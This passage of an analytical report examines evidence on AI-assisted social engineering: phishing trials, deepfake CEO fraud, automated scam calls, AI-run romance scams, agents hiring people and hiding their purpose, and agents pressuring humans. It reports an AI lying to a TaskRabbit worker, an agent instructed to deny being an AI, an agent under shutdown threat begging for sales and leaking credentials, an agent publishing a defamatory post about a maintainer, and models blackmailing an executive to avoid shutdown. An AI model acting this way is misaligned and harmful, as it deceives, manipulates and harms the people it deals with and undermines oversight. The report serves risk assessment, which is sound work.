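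The researchers conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates the effect. Only employees with a web presence could receive personalised emails, and most of those who got generic emails had none. The researchers did assign 600 employees with a web presence to generic emails, and about 5 percent clicked on the human-written one and 7 percent on the AI-written one. Personalisation raised clicks by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2 compared with this group.

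The personalised emails also worked less well on the people the system had found the most about. Only 6 percent of this group clicked, compared with more than 12 percent of everyone else who got a personalised email, and generic emails worked almost as well on this group. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles and drifted away from the specific facts. People with a large web presence may also be more used to unexpected invitations, but this can't be the whole explanation, because they responded to generic emails only slightly less than others with a web presence did.

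In Heiding's trial the AI matched the human experts, while in Czybik's a human got more than twice as many clicks as the AI. The two results are compatible. Heiding's team compared one of the best models of 2024 with experts who sent everyone the same email. Czybik's team compared small downloadable models, chosen partly for speed, with a specialist who researched each target. Nobody has yet published a large trial of a leading 2026 model against a specialist who gets equal time and information.

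The click rates, 54 percent and 10 percent, aren't comparable either, because Heiding's participants had volunteered to receive emails. The Braunschweig staff had been warned the week before that a phishing exercise was coming, though not exactly when.

### Clicks, passwords and ratings

Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, point out that clicking a link can be harmless because modern security tools check links and block automatic downloads, so attackers often need the target to type a password into a convincing fake website. They asked 40 AI coding agents to copy a website. None refused, but many of the weaker models produced no working page. The researchers didn't test the copies on people.

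The number of clicks doesn't reliably predict how many people will enter their passwords. In Bethany and colleagues' trial, half of the people who clicked the link from a supposed supervisor entered data, compared with 23 percent of those who clicked the job offer. The trials by Heiding and Czybik counted only clicks, so nobody knows how many of their participants would have entered data.

Surveys are further removed from real behaviour. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers simulated emails and told them these were phishing. Participants said they would open the link 32 percent of the time when GPT-4o wrote the email using only their workplace, and 43 percent when it also used their name, job, responsibilities, a colleague and a shared project. These figures are weak evidence of how people treat their real inboxes, but the participants'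 explanations are useful. Details that fitted their routine made an email convincing, and wrong details could make them doubt it. One person became suspicious because an email mentioned lesson plans, which weren't part of their job.

Some researchers use AI models instead of people to judge phishing messages. In *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?*, Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki (2025) had Meta's Llama 3.1 write the messages and also act as the recipient, scoring from 1 to 10 how likely it was to click. They kept the strategies that scored best, combined or altered them, and repeated the process. The messages that Llama 3.1 scores highest may not be the ones that deceive people. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also relied largely on models to rate about 18,000 emails, though they added a user study in which people found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing. They never sent the emails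 to the people whose profiles they had used.

### Fifty attempts

As with the phone hackers' calls, many attempts can make up for a low success rate, but each one also risks a report. Suppose each email has a 5 percent chance of getting what the attacker wants and a 2 percent chance of making the recipient alert security. The first figure is close to the share of people who entered data in Bethany's trial, and the second is invented. If the attacker emails 50 people who act independently, the chance of at least one success is about 92 percent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and the chance of at least one report is about 64 percent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The chance of a success without any report is about 34 percent.

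Reporting a deceptive email helps only if it happens quickly. In the Indiana experiment, 70 percent of the successful logins happened within the first 12 hours, so a security team that read its reports the next morning would have been too late to stop most of them. Personalised emails may also draw fewer reports. Among Francia's participants who said they wouldn't click, 37 percent would have reported the least personalised emails and 28 percent the most personalised ones, which more of them would have deleted instead.

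The emails may not succeed or fail independently, because one filter protects all the recipients and one warning can reach them all. Suppose the filter blocks the whole batch half the time, and otherwise each email has a 10 percent chance of success. Each email's average chance is still 5 percent, but the chance of at least one success falls from 92 to about 50 percent. Colleagues who discuss the emails they receive have a similar effect. Personalisation helps the attacker, since two people who received different emails from different senders may not realise that the emails are part of the same attack.

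One success may also not be enough. A stolen password may fail at a second login check, or open an account with no access to anything valuable. If only one employee can approve a payment, the attacker's chance with that person is still 5 percent.

An attacker who takes over one account can send the next messages from an address that recipients trust. If a supervisor's real account emailed ten subordinates, and each had the 11 percent chance of entering data seen in Bethany's trial, the attacker would have a 69 percent chance of getting at least one more victim. A real attack at that university spread in this way to seven accounts. The attackers were trying to divert payments overseas, and staff spent more than 2,000 hours responding. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the USENIX study's researchers work, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise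 some of their accounts.

### Cheaper, better or more frequent?

The trials strongly support the cost part of the weak claim. At the rates in Czybik's study, getting one click costs an attacker about 30 cents with AI, or takes a specialist 29 minutes by hand. A specialist writes better emails but could not write to 3,310 people in a couple of days.

Profits are much less certain. Heiding and colleagues assume that each victim loses $136 and that between 0.6 and 7.9 percent of clicks lead to a payment. They took these percentages from legitimate online marketing because they found no credible figures for fraud. Using a middle value of 2.35 percent and assuming that 54 percent of people click, they estimate that a criminal with low living costs would have to email about 9,900 people to recover the cost of building the tool. With the 10 percent click rate from Czybik's trial, the number rises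 to about 70,000, and filters would have many more chances to recognise the sender. Coding agents have probably made such a tool cheaper to build since then, which would lower both numbers.

Phishing emails written by AI also work better than the mass emails they would replace, though the gain is closer to a doubling than to the jump from 16 to 72 percent. They haven't clearly outperformed emails by skilled human writers. All of these trials used models now well behind the best, so current ones may do better. But the AI that beat champion debaters at changing political opinions did so mainly by supplying more facts faster, and a short email leaves little room for that.

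None of the trials tests the middle claim, because the researchers chose the targets, arranged the delivery and, in two trials, made sure that no filter interfered. The trials also can't show whether phishing has become more frequent. Incidents at the university in Bethany's study rose by 15 percent between 2022 and 2023, from 1,947 to 2,245, and the researchers suggest that AI may be to blame. The timing fits, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but the university's records don't show who or what wrote the emails.

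## Impersonation by voice and video, and long relationships

In the phishing trials, each person received one email and either clicked the link or didn't. A conversation gives the target more chances to test the other person. An employee on the phone can ask who else knows about a request, or mention a colleague to see whether the caller recognises the name. The caller has to answer immediately, but no mail filter screens the call, and the caller can hear how the employee reacts and abandon a story that isn't working.

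A caller who sounds like someone the employee knows may face fewer questions. People treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, and a face on a video call as stronger proof, because until recently very few impostors could imitate either. In the Indiana University experiment, a friend's forged name on an email was enough to get most students' passwords. People may keep trusting voices and faces out of habit long after software can copy them.

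### Copying a voice or a face

Voice-cloning software learns the pitch, accent and other features of a voice from a recording that may be only seconds long. Chief executives are easy to copy because they give interviews and speak to investors in public. The software can read text aloud in the copied voice or convert an impostor's live speech into it. With conversion, a person decides what to say and the conversation flows normally, but the impostor's own rhythm and choice of words come through. Reading text aloud lets an AI model hold the whole conversation, though the other person may notice a delay before each reply.

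Live video imitation tracks an impostor's face and draws someone else's face over it in every frame. It works best when the impostor looks straight at the camera in good light. A hand in front of the mouth or a turn of the head can distort the false face. Newer software has less trouble with this, and a poor connection hides many faults. Criminals often keep such calls short. Insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia told researchers that they routinely swapped faces for brief video calls meant to prove that an invented person was real (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025, *Love, Lies, and Language Models*).

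A copied voice doesn't give the caller any of the real person's knowledge, such as what a chief executive discussed with an employee last week. Kevin Mitnick solved this problem by calling other employees first to learn the details. Another solution is a pretext that makes questions seem inappropriate, and the fraudsters in an American case relied heavily on one.

### An alleged $129 million fraud

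On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit for fraud, identity theft and money laundering. The title of the U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), overstates the technology. According to Brinsa, in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, the indictment calls it artificial intelligence. Spanish authorities arrested Soall in June and Hazan in August, and British authorities arrested Sheetrit in September. The United States has requested their extradition. No court has tested the allegations, and lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026).

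Prosecutors allege that the group targeted thousands of companies, and ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) dates the scheme from July 2024 to February 2026. The targets were usually accounting staff who could approve large payments. In October 2024, one of them, at a New York investment bank, received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive. The email came through an electronic signature service and asked for help with a confidential deal. It included a nondisclosure agreement, a contract not to discuss a subject, and named an outside lawyer to call.

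In the usual version of the scheme, the group then arranged a phone or video call in which AI imitated the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The supposed executive sent the employee to a lawyer at a large international firm. The group generally used the names of real lawyers, so an employee who looked one up would have found that the lawyer existed and worked at that firm. Another impostor played the lawyer and eventually told the employee where to send the money.

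A doubtful employee could check the executive's story with the fake lawyer, who already knew about the deal and so seemed to confirm it independently, although both belonged to the same group. The agreement and the lawyer also gave the employee reasons not to consult anyone else. According to prosecutors, Soall kept a handwritten script for these calls. Brinsa quotes a passage in which the lawyer explains that one of the companies is publicly listed, so "confidentiality is a greater priority". If an employee asked whether any colleagues had signed the agreement, the scripted answer was that nobody had yet and that the chief executive had expected the question, which would have made talking to a colleague feel like disobeying the boss.

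Prosecutors attribute only the imitation to AI. As far as the published documents show, people chose the targets, wrote the script and handled the money. Soall allegedly played mainly British lawyers, while Hazan and Sheetrit allegedly laundered the proceeds, which went to accounts in nine countries before the group converted them into cryptocurrency. *3 Men Charged in Alleged $129M Scheme to Impersonate CEOs With Superintelligence* (McClallen, 2026) reports that the release also mentions imitating lawyers' voices or images. But an employee who had never heard the real lawyer speak couldn't have noticed a wrong voice, so AI would have added little there.

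It's unclear how much AI did on the calls from the chief executive. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out that the release doesn't name the tools or explain how the imitation worked. An impostor may have spoken through the copied voice or typed text for the software to read out. If the allegations are true, the case supports the weak claim, because AI improved a fraud that criminals had practised for years without it. It would support the middle claim only if an AI agent ran the conversations, which nobody has alleged.

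The release lists six victims, who lost about $31.9 million in total. Individual losses range from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. If the average loss of $5.3 million were typical, a total of $129 million would mean about 24 victims. Prosecutors may have listed the larger losses, so there could be many more. But even 100 victims would be at most 5 percent of the thousands of companies that the group allegedly approached, so most attempts failed. At the New York bank, the employee authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million, but *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that another department stopped it. The losses are so large that a few successes make the scheme extremely profitable.

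In early 2024, fraudsters had used a similar pretext to steal about $25 million from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee was suspicious of an email about a secret transaction, but then joined a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had made the videos in advance from public recordings, and that they gave the employee instructions without having a real conversation. The case therefore shows that familiar faces can overcome suspicion, but it provides little evidence about whether a live imitation can survive questions. The group in the American case allegedly imitated executives on calls with individual employees, which would have been a harder test.

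Such calls now seem fairly common. *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (Markovic, 2026) cites a survey by the research company Gartner in which 41 percent of corporate security chiefs reported at least one AI imitation on an employee's audio call in the past year, and 36 percent reported one on a video call. These figures don't show how many of the incidents caused a loss, and they leave out any imitation that nobody noticed.

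### Phone calls made entirely by software

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI model could conduct a fraudulent call by itself. The system, ViKing, converted the other person's speech into text, had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write a reply, and read the reply aloud in a ready-made voice. The voice did not imitate anyone the participants knew.

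The researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them a mixture of public and confidential information. Each person received three calls in random order, without knowing that the callers were AI. Two callers asked for information that a secretary could properly share, and the other asked for confidential information. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last.

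| Warning to participants | Gave the CEO's direct number | Gave their Social Security number | Gave their password | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of what is confidential | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
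| A video about earlier phone attacks on the company | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

In total, 124 people (52 percent) gave the caller a secret. The general warning did almost nothing to protect the chief executive's number, perhaps because people didn't think of it as confidential until they saw it in a list of examples. The small difference between the last two groups could be due to chance.

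These rates are probably much higher than they would be in a real office. The secrets were invented, so participants lost nothing by giving them away, and the instructions asked them to be professional and helpful. Tu and colleagues' recorded calls to real work phones had a far lower success rate, although most of those calls reached answering machines. Figueiredo and colleagues had no human callers to compare with ViKing, so their experiment can't show whether the AI did better or worse than a person would.

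Of the 116 participants who did not reveal the secret, 48 offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked the caller to send an email, and ViKing hung up. A human fraudster, or an AI agent with an email account, could have followed up. ViKing got the secret from inexperienced people playing a role, but an ordinary office procedure stopped it, so it falls short of what the middle claim requires.

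The software was also fairly easy to recognise. Its average delay before a reply was more than 2.1 seconds in a quarter of the calls, whereas people in conversation usually answer within a fraction of a second. ViKing often mistook a pause for the end of a sentence and interrupted, which caused particular trouble when someone spelled out a password one character at a time. It invented answers to unexpected questions, and one participant ended the call after it made up a name for the chief executive. Newer voice models can process speech without first turning it into text, which shortens the delay, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find fewer of these faults.

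Recognising the AI didn't always protect people, however. When told afterwards that the callers were AI, 82 percent of participants said they had realised it immediately or after a few exchanges. Since 52 percent gave away a secret, at least a third of all participants must have done both. Some may have overstated how early they noticed, or may have realised only on a later call. But people are used to automated phone systems, and someone who hears a machine may assume that a company has a legitimate reason for using one, in which case a warning to listen for artificial voices would not help.

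Each fraudulent call cost about 39 cents, mostly for the synthetic voice. Given the success rates, each secret cost between 50 cents and $1.16 to obtain. The saving over a human caller is trivial for a fraud like the one in New York, since a group that steals $5 million from a company can afford to pay a person to talk for an afternoon. The saving matters more when a fraud takes weeks of work for each victim.

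### A week of messages

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger becomes the victim's friend or partner over weeks or months of text messages, then recommends a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are victims of human trafficking. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, of whom 115 were low-level workers and 30 had more senior or specialised roles.

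In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff found victims and built relationships with them. The rest included the managers who persuaded victims to invest. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate, improve their wording and draft replies from the chat history. Nobody reported that AI agents were running whole relationships. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI models. Model prices have fallen since then, so this may change.

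The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could build the relationships. They told volunteers that they would exchange WhatsApp messages with two people for a week as part of a study of online relationships. One partner was in fact an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The volunteers spent at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, and all conversations were platonic. The agent added typing errors and delays, went offline at night and sometimes restarted a conversation that had gone quiet. A single instruction from the researchers was enough to make it deny being an AI when anyone asked.

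The 22 people who finished the main study, out of 32 who started, reported significantly more trust in the AI than in the human partner. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection, while the difference in how reliable the partners seemed could have been chance. Participants sent between 70 and 80 percent of their messages to the AI, which one of them called "a very good listener".

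On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten people (46 percent) did so for the AI and four (18 percent) for the human. With a gap of only six people, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so people who wanted to be more organised and had no interest in puzzles would have favoured the AI's request whichever partner they trusted more.

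The human partners were a weak comparison too. They were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better. But the AI had some advantages that more training wouldn't remove. It never got bored, could always reply within minutes, and could be equally attentive to thousands of people.

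The participants had no strong reason to refuse to install a harmless app, whereas a scam's victim has to send savings to a stranger's investment platform. In the real operations, workers pass the victim to a senior specialist at that point. Insiders said this stage was too important to automate, because the specialist has to improvise when a victim resists and a mistake can waste weeks of work. The experiment therefore supports the idea that AI could replace much of the labour, but not that it could complete the fraud alone.

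### What months of contact would add

The strong claim requires people who keep helping for a long time, as victims of romance scams do. These victims send money repeatedly, and according to Gressel and colleagues they often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to someone they have never met.

Time helps the deceiver partly because trust builds up. After two months of friendly messages, none of which asked for anything suspicious, the victim has many reasons to believe the other person is kind and honest. The requests can then grow gradually. A victim first invests a small sum, sees a profit on the fake platform and is often able to withdraw some real money. A larger investment then seems like more of the same, and refusing it would mean admitting that the earlier ones might have been a mistake. An AI could use the same approach to get other kinds of help, such as asking a laboratory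 worker for advice, later for a document, and much later for access to a room.

Longer contact had the opposite effect in Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment, where people could recognise some of the AI's wrong answers. Scammers prevent this by controlling what the victim can check. The fake platform shows a profit that doesn't exist, and a successful withdrawal makes the profit seem real. Long contact is therefore most useful to a deceiver who can also fake the results. Faking them would be harder for an AI that asks a biologist to do real experiments, since the biologist sees what happens in the laboratory.

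An AI can also maintain many relationships at once. Workers in the compounds already manage dozens of conversations each, but they get tired and mix up their victims, and somebody has to house and guard the workers. Running more copies of an AI would take only more computing power. This lets the operator approach many people and keep only the promising ones. Scammers already do this, dropping people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply. The victims who lose their savings are therefore a small, selected group, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a particular guard or scientist would respond.

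Months of contact also give a deceiver more chances to make mistakes. An invented person needs a job, a family and a past, and each new message might contradict an old one. The agent in the experiment worked from daily summaries and the 20 most recent messages, so it could forget anything that a summary left out. Some participants briefly suspected that it wasn't human, usually because it knew about so many subjects. Current models can process far more of a conversation at once, which should reduce contradictions. They still can't meet the target in person, and after six months an excuse for never meeting becomes hard to believe. An AI could hire someone to go in its place, but that person could later expose it.

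Suppose an AI has 10,000 such relationships, and each has a 1 percent chance per day of ending because the target becomes suspicious. About 93 percent would remain after a week (0.99⁷), but only about 16 percent, or roughly 1,600 people, would remain after 180 days. If 2 percent of the targets who became suspicious reported the contact, there would be almost 170 reports. These numbers are invented, and the daily risk would probably change as the requests grew. With rates like these, a criminal willing to take money from anybody could make a lot of money, while a plan that depends on one particular person would usually lose that person within six months.

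The reports would be more dangerous if they revealed a common pattern. Copies of one model may tell similar life stories or use the same photographs, so investigators who recognised one fake identity could search for the rest. Automated message screening might miss these identities. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, which flagged none of them because friendly messages contain nothing forbidden.

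Replacing scam workers with AI would also leave fewer witnesses who could talk to the police. Much of what outsiders know about the scam compounds comes from workers who left. The AI's conversations might still be on the model provider's servers, unless the criminals ran a downloaded model on their own computers.

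## Getting people to do the work: pay, appeals and threats

An employee can give away a password in a minute. Getting someone to collect a parcel, photograph a building or run an experiment takes more arranging. The AI has to find the person, explain the task, give them a reason to finish it and notice if it goes wrong.

Most people who work for strangers do it for pay, and many never learn what the work is for. People also help out of sympathy or loyalty, or because they fear what will happen if they refuse. An AI could therefore use pay, concealment of the purpose, appeals or threats, and each requires different things. To pay someone, it needs money and an account to send it from, and banks open accounts only for people and companies they can identify. Cryptocurrency removes the need for a bank, but the AI still needs the money. To hide the purpose, it also needs a cover story and tasks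 that make sense on their own. An appeal to sympathy costs almost nothing to send, but the AI needs an identity that people can care about. To threaten someone, it needs something the victim fears, and the victim has to believe that giving in will end the matter. For all four, the AI needs a way to reach people, and for work done away from a screen, it also needs a way to check that the work was done.

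### Hiring people openly

The best-known early case dates from 2023, when OpenAI reported on tests of its GPT-4 model by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had told GPT-4 to reason in writing, and it wrote that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for GPT-4, so the case shows that a model could invent a suitable lie when a worker became suspicious, but not that it could have organised the job alone.

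AI agents now have less reason to lie about what they are, because they can hire people through a marketplace that invites them to. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, offers people for errands such as collecting a package or inspecting a shop. AI models can connect to it directly, and it holds the payment until the customer approves the work. By December, it was advertising more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a hiring agent usually works for a company or developer who has connected it to the site, so the money normally comes from a person too.

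It is harder to find out who posts the tasks. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings public on 20 February. Customers had posted 204 of them through the ordinary website and 99 through channels meant for software. Some of the 99 were clearly automated. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. But automation doesn't show that an AI decided what to ask for, because a person can write a program that posts listings or tell an agent exactly what to post. Software can also operate the ordinary website, so the number of automated listings may be higher than 99.

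*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) later examined 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. The site's own labels identified the customer as human in 676 cases and as an agent or bot in 72, which came from only 20 displayed names. But the labels are unreliable. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including every one that had arrived through the software channels. A worker therefore can't tell from the listing who is hiring, and nobody has a good estimate of how many tasks an AI chose to post on its own.

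Few of these tasks seem to have led to paid work. The February listings had room for 12,049 workers. Mehta and Deshkumar give inconsistent figures for how many of those places had been filled, the higher being 295, or 2.4 percent. Customers had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for one listing and sent a screenshot as proof, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. According to Artificial Studio (2026), a software company's blog, the German newspaper *Die Zeit* found no completed jobs and 400,000 fake profiles.

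A reporter for *WIRED* also earned nothing in two days on the site, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agent approached him, although he charged only $5 an hour. When he applied for tasks himself, an agent called Adi offered $110 for delivering flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office on behalf of an AI start-up. After he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. A human manager might have realised sooner that the messages were putting him off.

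The listings in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample typically had 29 applications each, for a median payment of $25. Finding applicants is therefore the easy part of hiring, at least for small legal tasks, but the customer still has to choose one, answer questions, judge the result and pay.

Judging the result is especially difficult for software that can't go and look. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37 percent of listings asked for photographs, 27 percent for video and 11 percent for evidence of where the worker had been. These figures count requests and don't show how well anybody checked the evidence. Workers can also now fake a photograph with AI in seconds. An AI could hire two people for the same errand and compare their answers, but that would double the cost and tell a second person about the task.

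### Paying people who don't know the purpose

Criminals already divide work so that the people who do it know very little. A money mule receives stolen money in their own bank account and forwards it, usually keeping a share. Some mules know that they are laundering money, but others answered an advertisement for a job "processing payments" from home. Reshipping recruits do the same with goods, receiving parcels bought with stolen cards, relabelling them and sending them abroad. The recruits' names and addresses appear in the records, which protects the organisers, and police who question a recruit may learn only an employer's email address.

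The internet made it possible to buy much smaller pieces of work, and criminals did so without any help from AI. In *Bad Job*, Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino of the US Federal Trade Commission examined websites that offer modest pay for short online tasks, and noted that the purposes are sometimes harmful. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research which found that about 30 percent of jobs on the website Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating accounts in bulk, and that people would solve a thousand CAPTCHAs for as little as a dollar.

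Similar requests appeared on RentAHuman within two weeks. Eight of the February listings were for people to open accounts. One of these, which Mehta and Deshkumar regard as recruitment of money mules, offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications. Four listings were for people to stand in for someone else, including an English speaker to attend a programmer's job interviews and daily meetings for $60 an hour. Another was for workers to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact face to face.

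The listings that best fit the idea of a machine directing people were less sinister. A system called GroundAssist posted at least seven, which asked workers to phone a particular organisation (a public library in the reported example) and send the answers to an address where a program would read them. The workers might reasonably have thought this was a survey, and it may have been. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that an attacker could use the same arrangement to have workers phone a company with a false story and collect information. The callers would sound sincere because they would believe the story.

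Winkler and Dealy's testers got into a company in 1995 through a series of small requests. If an AI divided up the work this way, the callers could know as little about its purpose as the people they called. The method suits an AI because planning, writing instructions and combining answers need only a computer. It works best for routine tasks that reveal little about their purpose, such as photographing a gate, and less well for skilled laboratory work.

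Helpers who don't know the purpose of their work also find out eventually. A mule's bank freezes the account, or a customer who never received a parcel turns up at the reshipper's door, so criminal groups constantly need new recruits. A worker may recognise a gate in the next day's news. A helper who meant no harm has less reason than an accomplice to keep quiet or avoid the police. Hiding the purpose therefore makes recruitment easier, but may leave the AI with less loyal helpers once something has visibly gone wrong.

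### Appeals to sympathy

An AI that nobody is funding has trouble getting money, and some agents have tried asking for it. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, September 2026) reported that the news site Futurism had received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on iLands, a platform where users create agents. The agents disclosed in the subject line that an AI had sent the email. Most of the emails offered something for sale, such as articles, fact-checking or the chance to "name any street on Earth".

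One agent, Yun, wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 and had received no orders in 26 days. It said that every action used up part of a limited budget, so it had to find work to survive. Its profile showed what looked like an AI-generated picture of a child. The platform's builders had apparently put its agents on a budget, but the emails don't show how much of the begging a user had asked for. The agents were trying to sell Futurism AI-written articles, which it didn't want and could have generated for free.

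The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis deliberately created a similar situation. They used OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, to build an agent that named itself Cass. They gave it email, social media accounts and a payment card. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes the results of about two weeks of tests. Fry published the results in a video, which Status-Q's *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026) dates to May.

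Cass could get a lot done online. When the team asked it to report a pothole, it complained to the council and also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament, signing the letter with Fry's name. It designed a mug with a programmers' joke on it and opened an online shop without being told how. The team then told Cass that they would switch it off and erase its memory if it hadn't sold a mug by 9 a.m. Cass told a newspaper's technology editor about the deadline, pitched the mug to the Science Museum in London and posted on social media, but nobody bought a mug.

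Cass's appeal was honest as far as Cass could know, and so were the iLands agents' statements that they were AIs. This honesty may have been why they failed. Claude did raise donations in the earlier experiment on charitable giving, but that money was for children and the participants had agreed to the conversation. Agents that pose as people may do better, like the one in Gressel and colleagues' study that got ten of 22 people to install an app. There is little evidence yet about people who know their friend is an AI and help it out of loyalty. The AI would not need a cover story for such helpers, and exposing its identity would not put them off.

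Strangers also had no reason to answer the emails from Cass and Yun, and no relationship to lose by ignoring them. A handful of failures is weak evidence of what would happen if agents sent a million such emails. If one recipient in ten thousand paid $20, the agents would collect $2,000, though mail filters would probably learn to recognise the message long before then.

Cass was also easy to deceive. The team had told it to share nothing sensitive with an engineer called George, who was really Fry using another phone number. George said that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and could be restored only if Cass disclosed everything. Cass gave him its passwords and other credentials, then posted them on a public website. An AI that coordinates many helpers has their names, the payment details and the plan, so one suspicious helper with a good pretext could trick it into exposing everybody.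 A more capable AI would be less gullible, but human criminals run the same risk when their leader talks too much.

### A public attack on a maintainer

Anyone can read the code of open-source software and propose changes to it. A project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, and so control what code reaches every computer that runs the software. In February 2026, an AI agent tried to shame a maintainer into changing his mind.

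Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a program for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reproduces, he describes how an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the program faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted at the time that the task was labelled "Good first issue" and that the maintainers had set it aside for beginners.

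The agent responded by publishing a blog post that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and claimed that he was insecure and afraid of being replaced. It had looked through his contributions to the project and searched the internet for personal information about him. Some of the details in the post were invented. The agent later apologised, but continued to propose changes to other projects.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February and called it a social experiment. Shambaugh reproduced the statement in a later Shamblog post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*. The operator had set up OpenClaw on an isolated virtual computer and told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When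 the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". A file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down if it was right and not to be an asshole.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. Nobody can verify this, and the operator left out the word "not" in the sentence that should say they did not tell the agent what to write. Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was only pretending to be an AI. He based the first figure partly on how fast the long posts appeared during 59 hours of continuous activity. If the agent did act without direction, it chose the target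 and the method itself, using accounts, a blog and a combative character that people had given it.

The attack didn't get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth including anyway. But Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – More Things Have Happened*, estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked directly to its post. He thought the same attack would already work on someone more vulnerable.

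The post was a poor way to apply pressure because it left the agent with nothing to bargain with. A blackmailer offers silence in return for obedience, but MJ Rathbun had already published everything. The dispute was also public, so Shambaugh could give his own account and get support from other maintainers. In a test by UK government researchers, an agent tried to talk a maintainer into accepting malware. Shambaugh's case comes close to the middle claim, since an agent apparently chose on its own to pressure a real person who guarded a real defence. It falls short because he refused and the agent relied more on pressure than on deception.

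### Blackmail in simulated companies

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether AI models would use private threats. It placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them send emails on their own. In the best-known scenario, the model could read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair.

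The models often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) reported rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The scenario was designed to leave the models few alternatives. In a description reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic said that the models misbehaved when this was necessary to pursue their goals, and that it knew of no such case in real use. An Anthropic researcher quoted by Willison said that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people".

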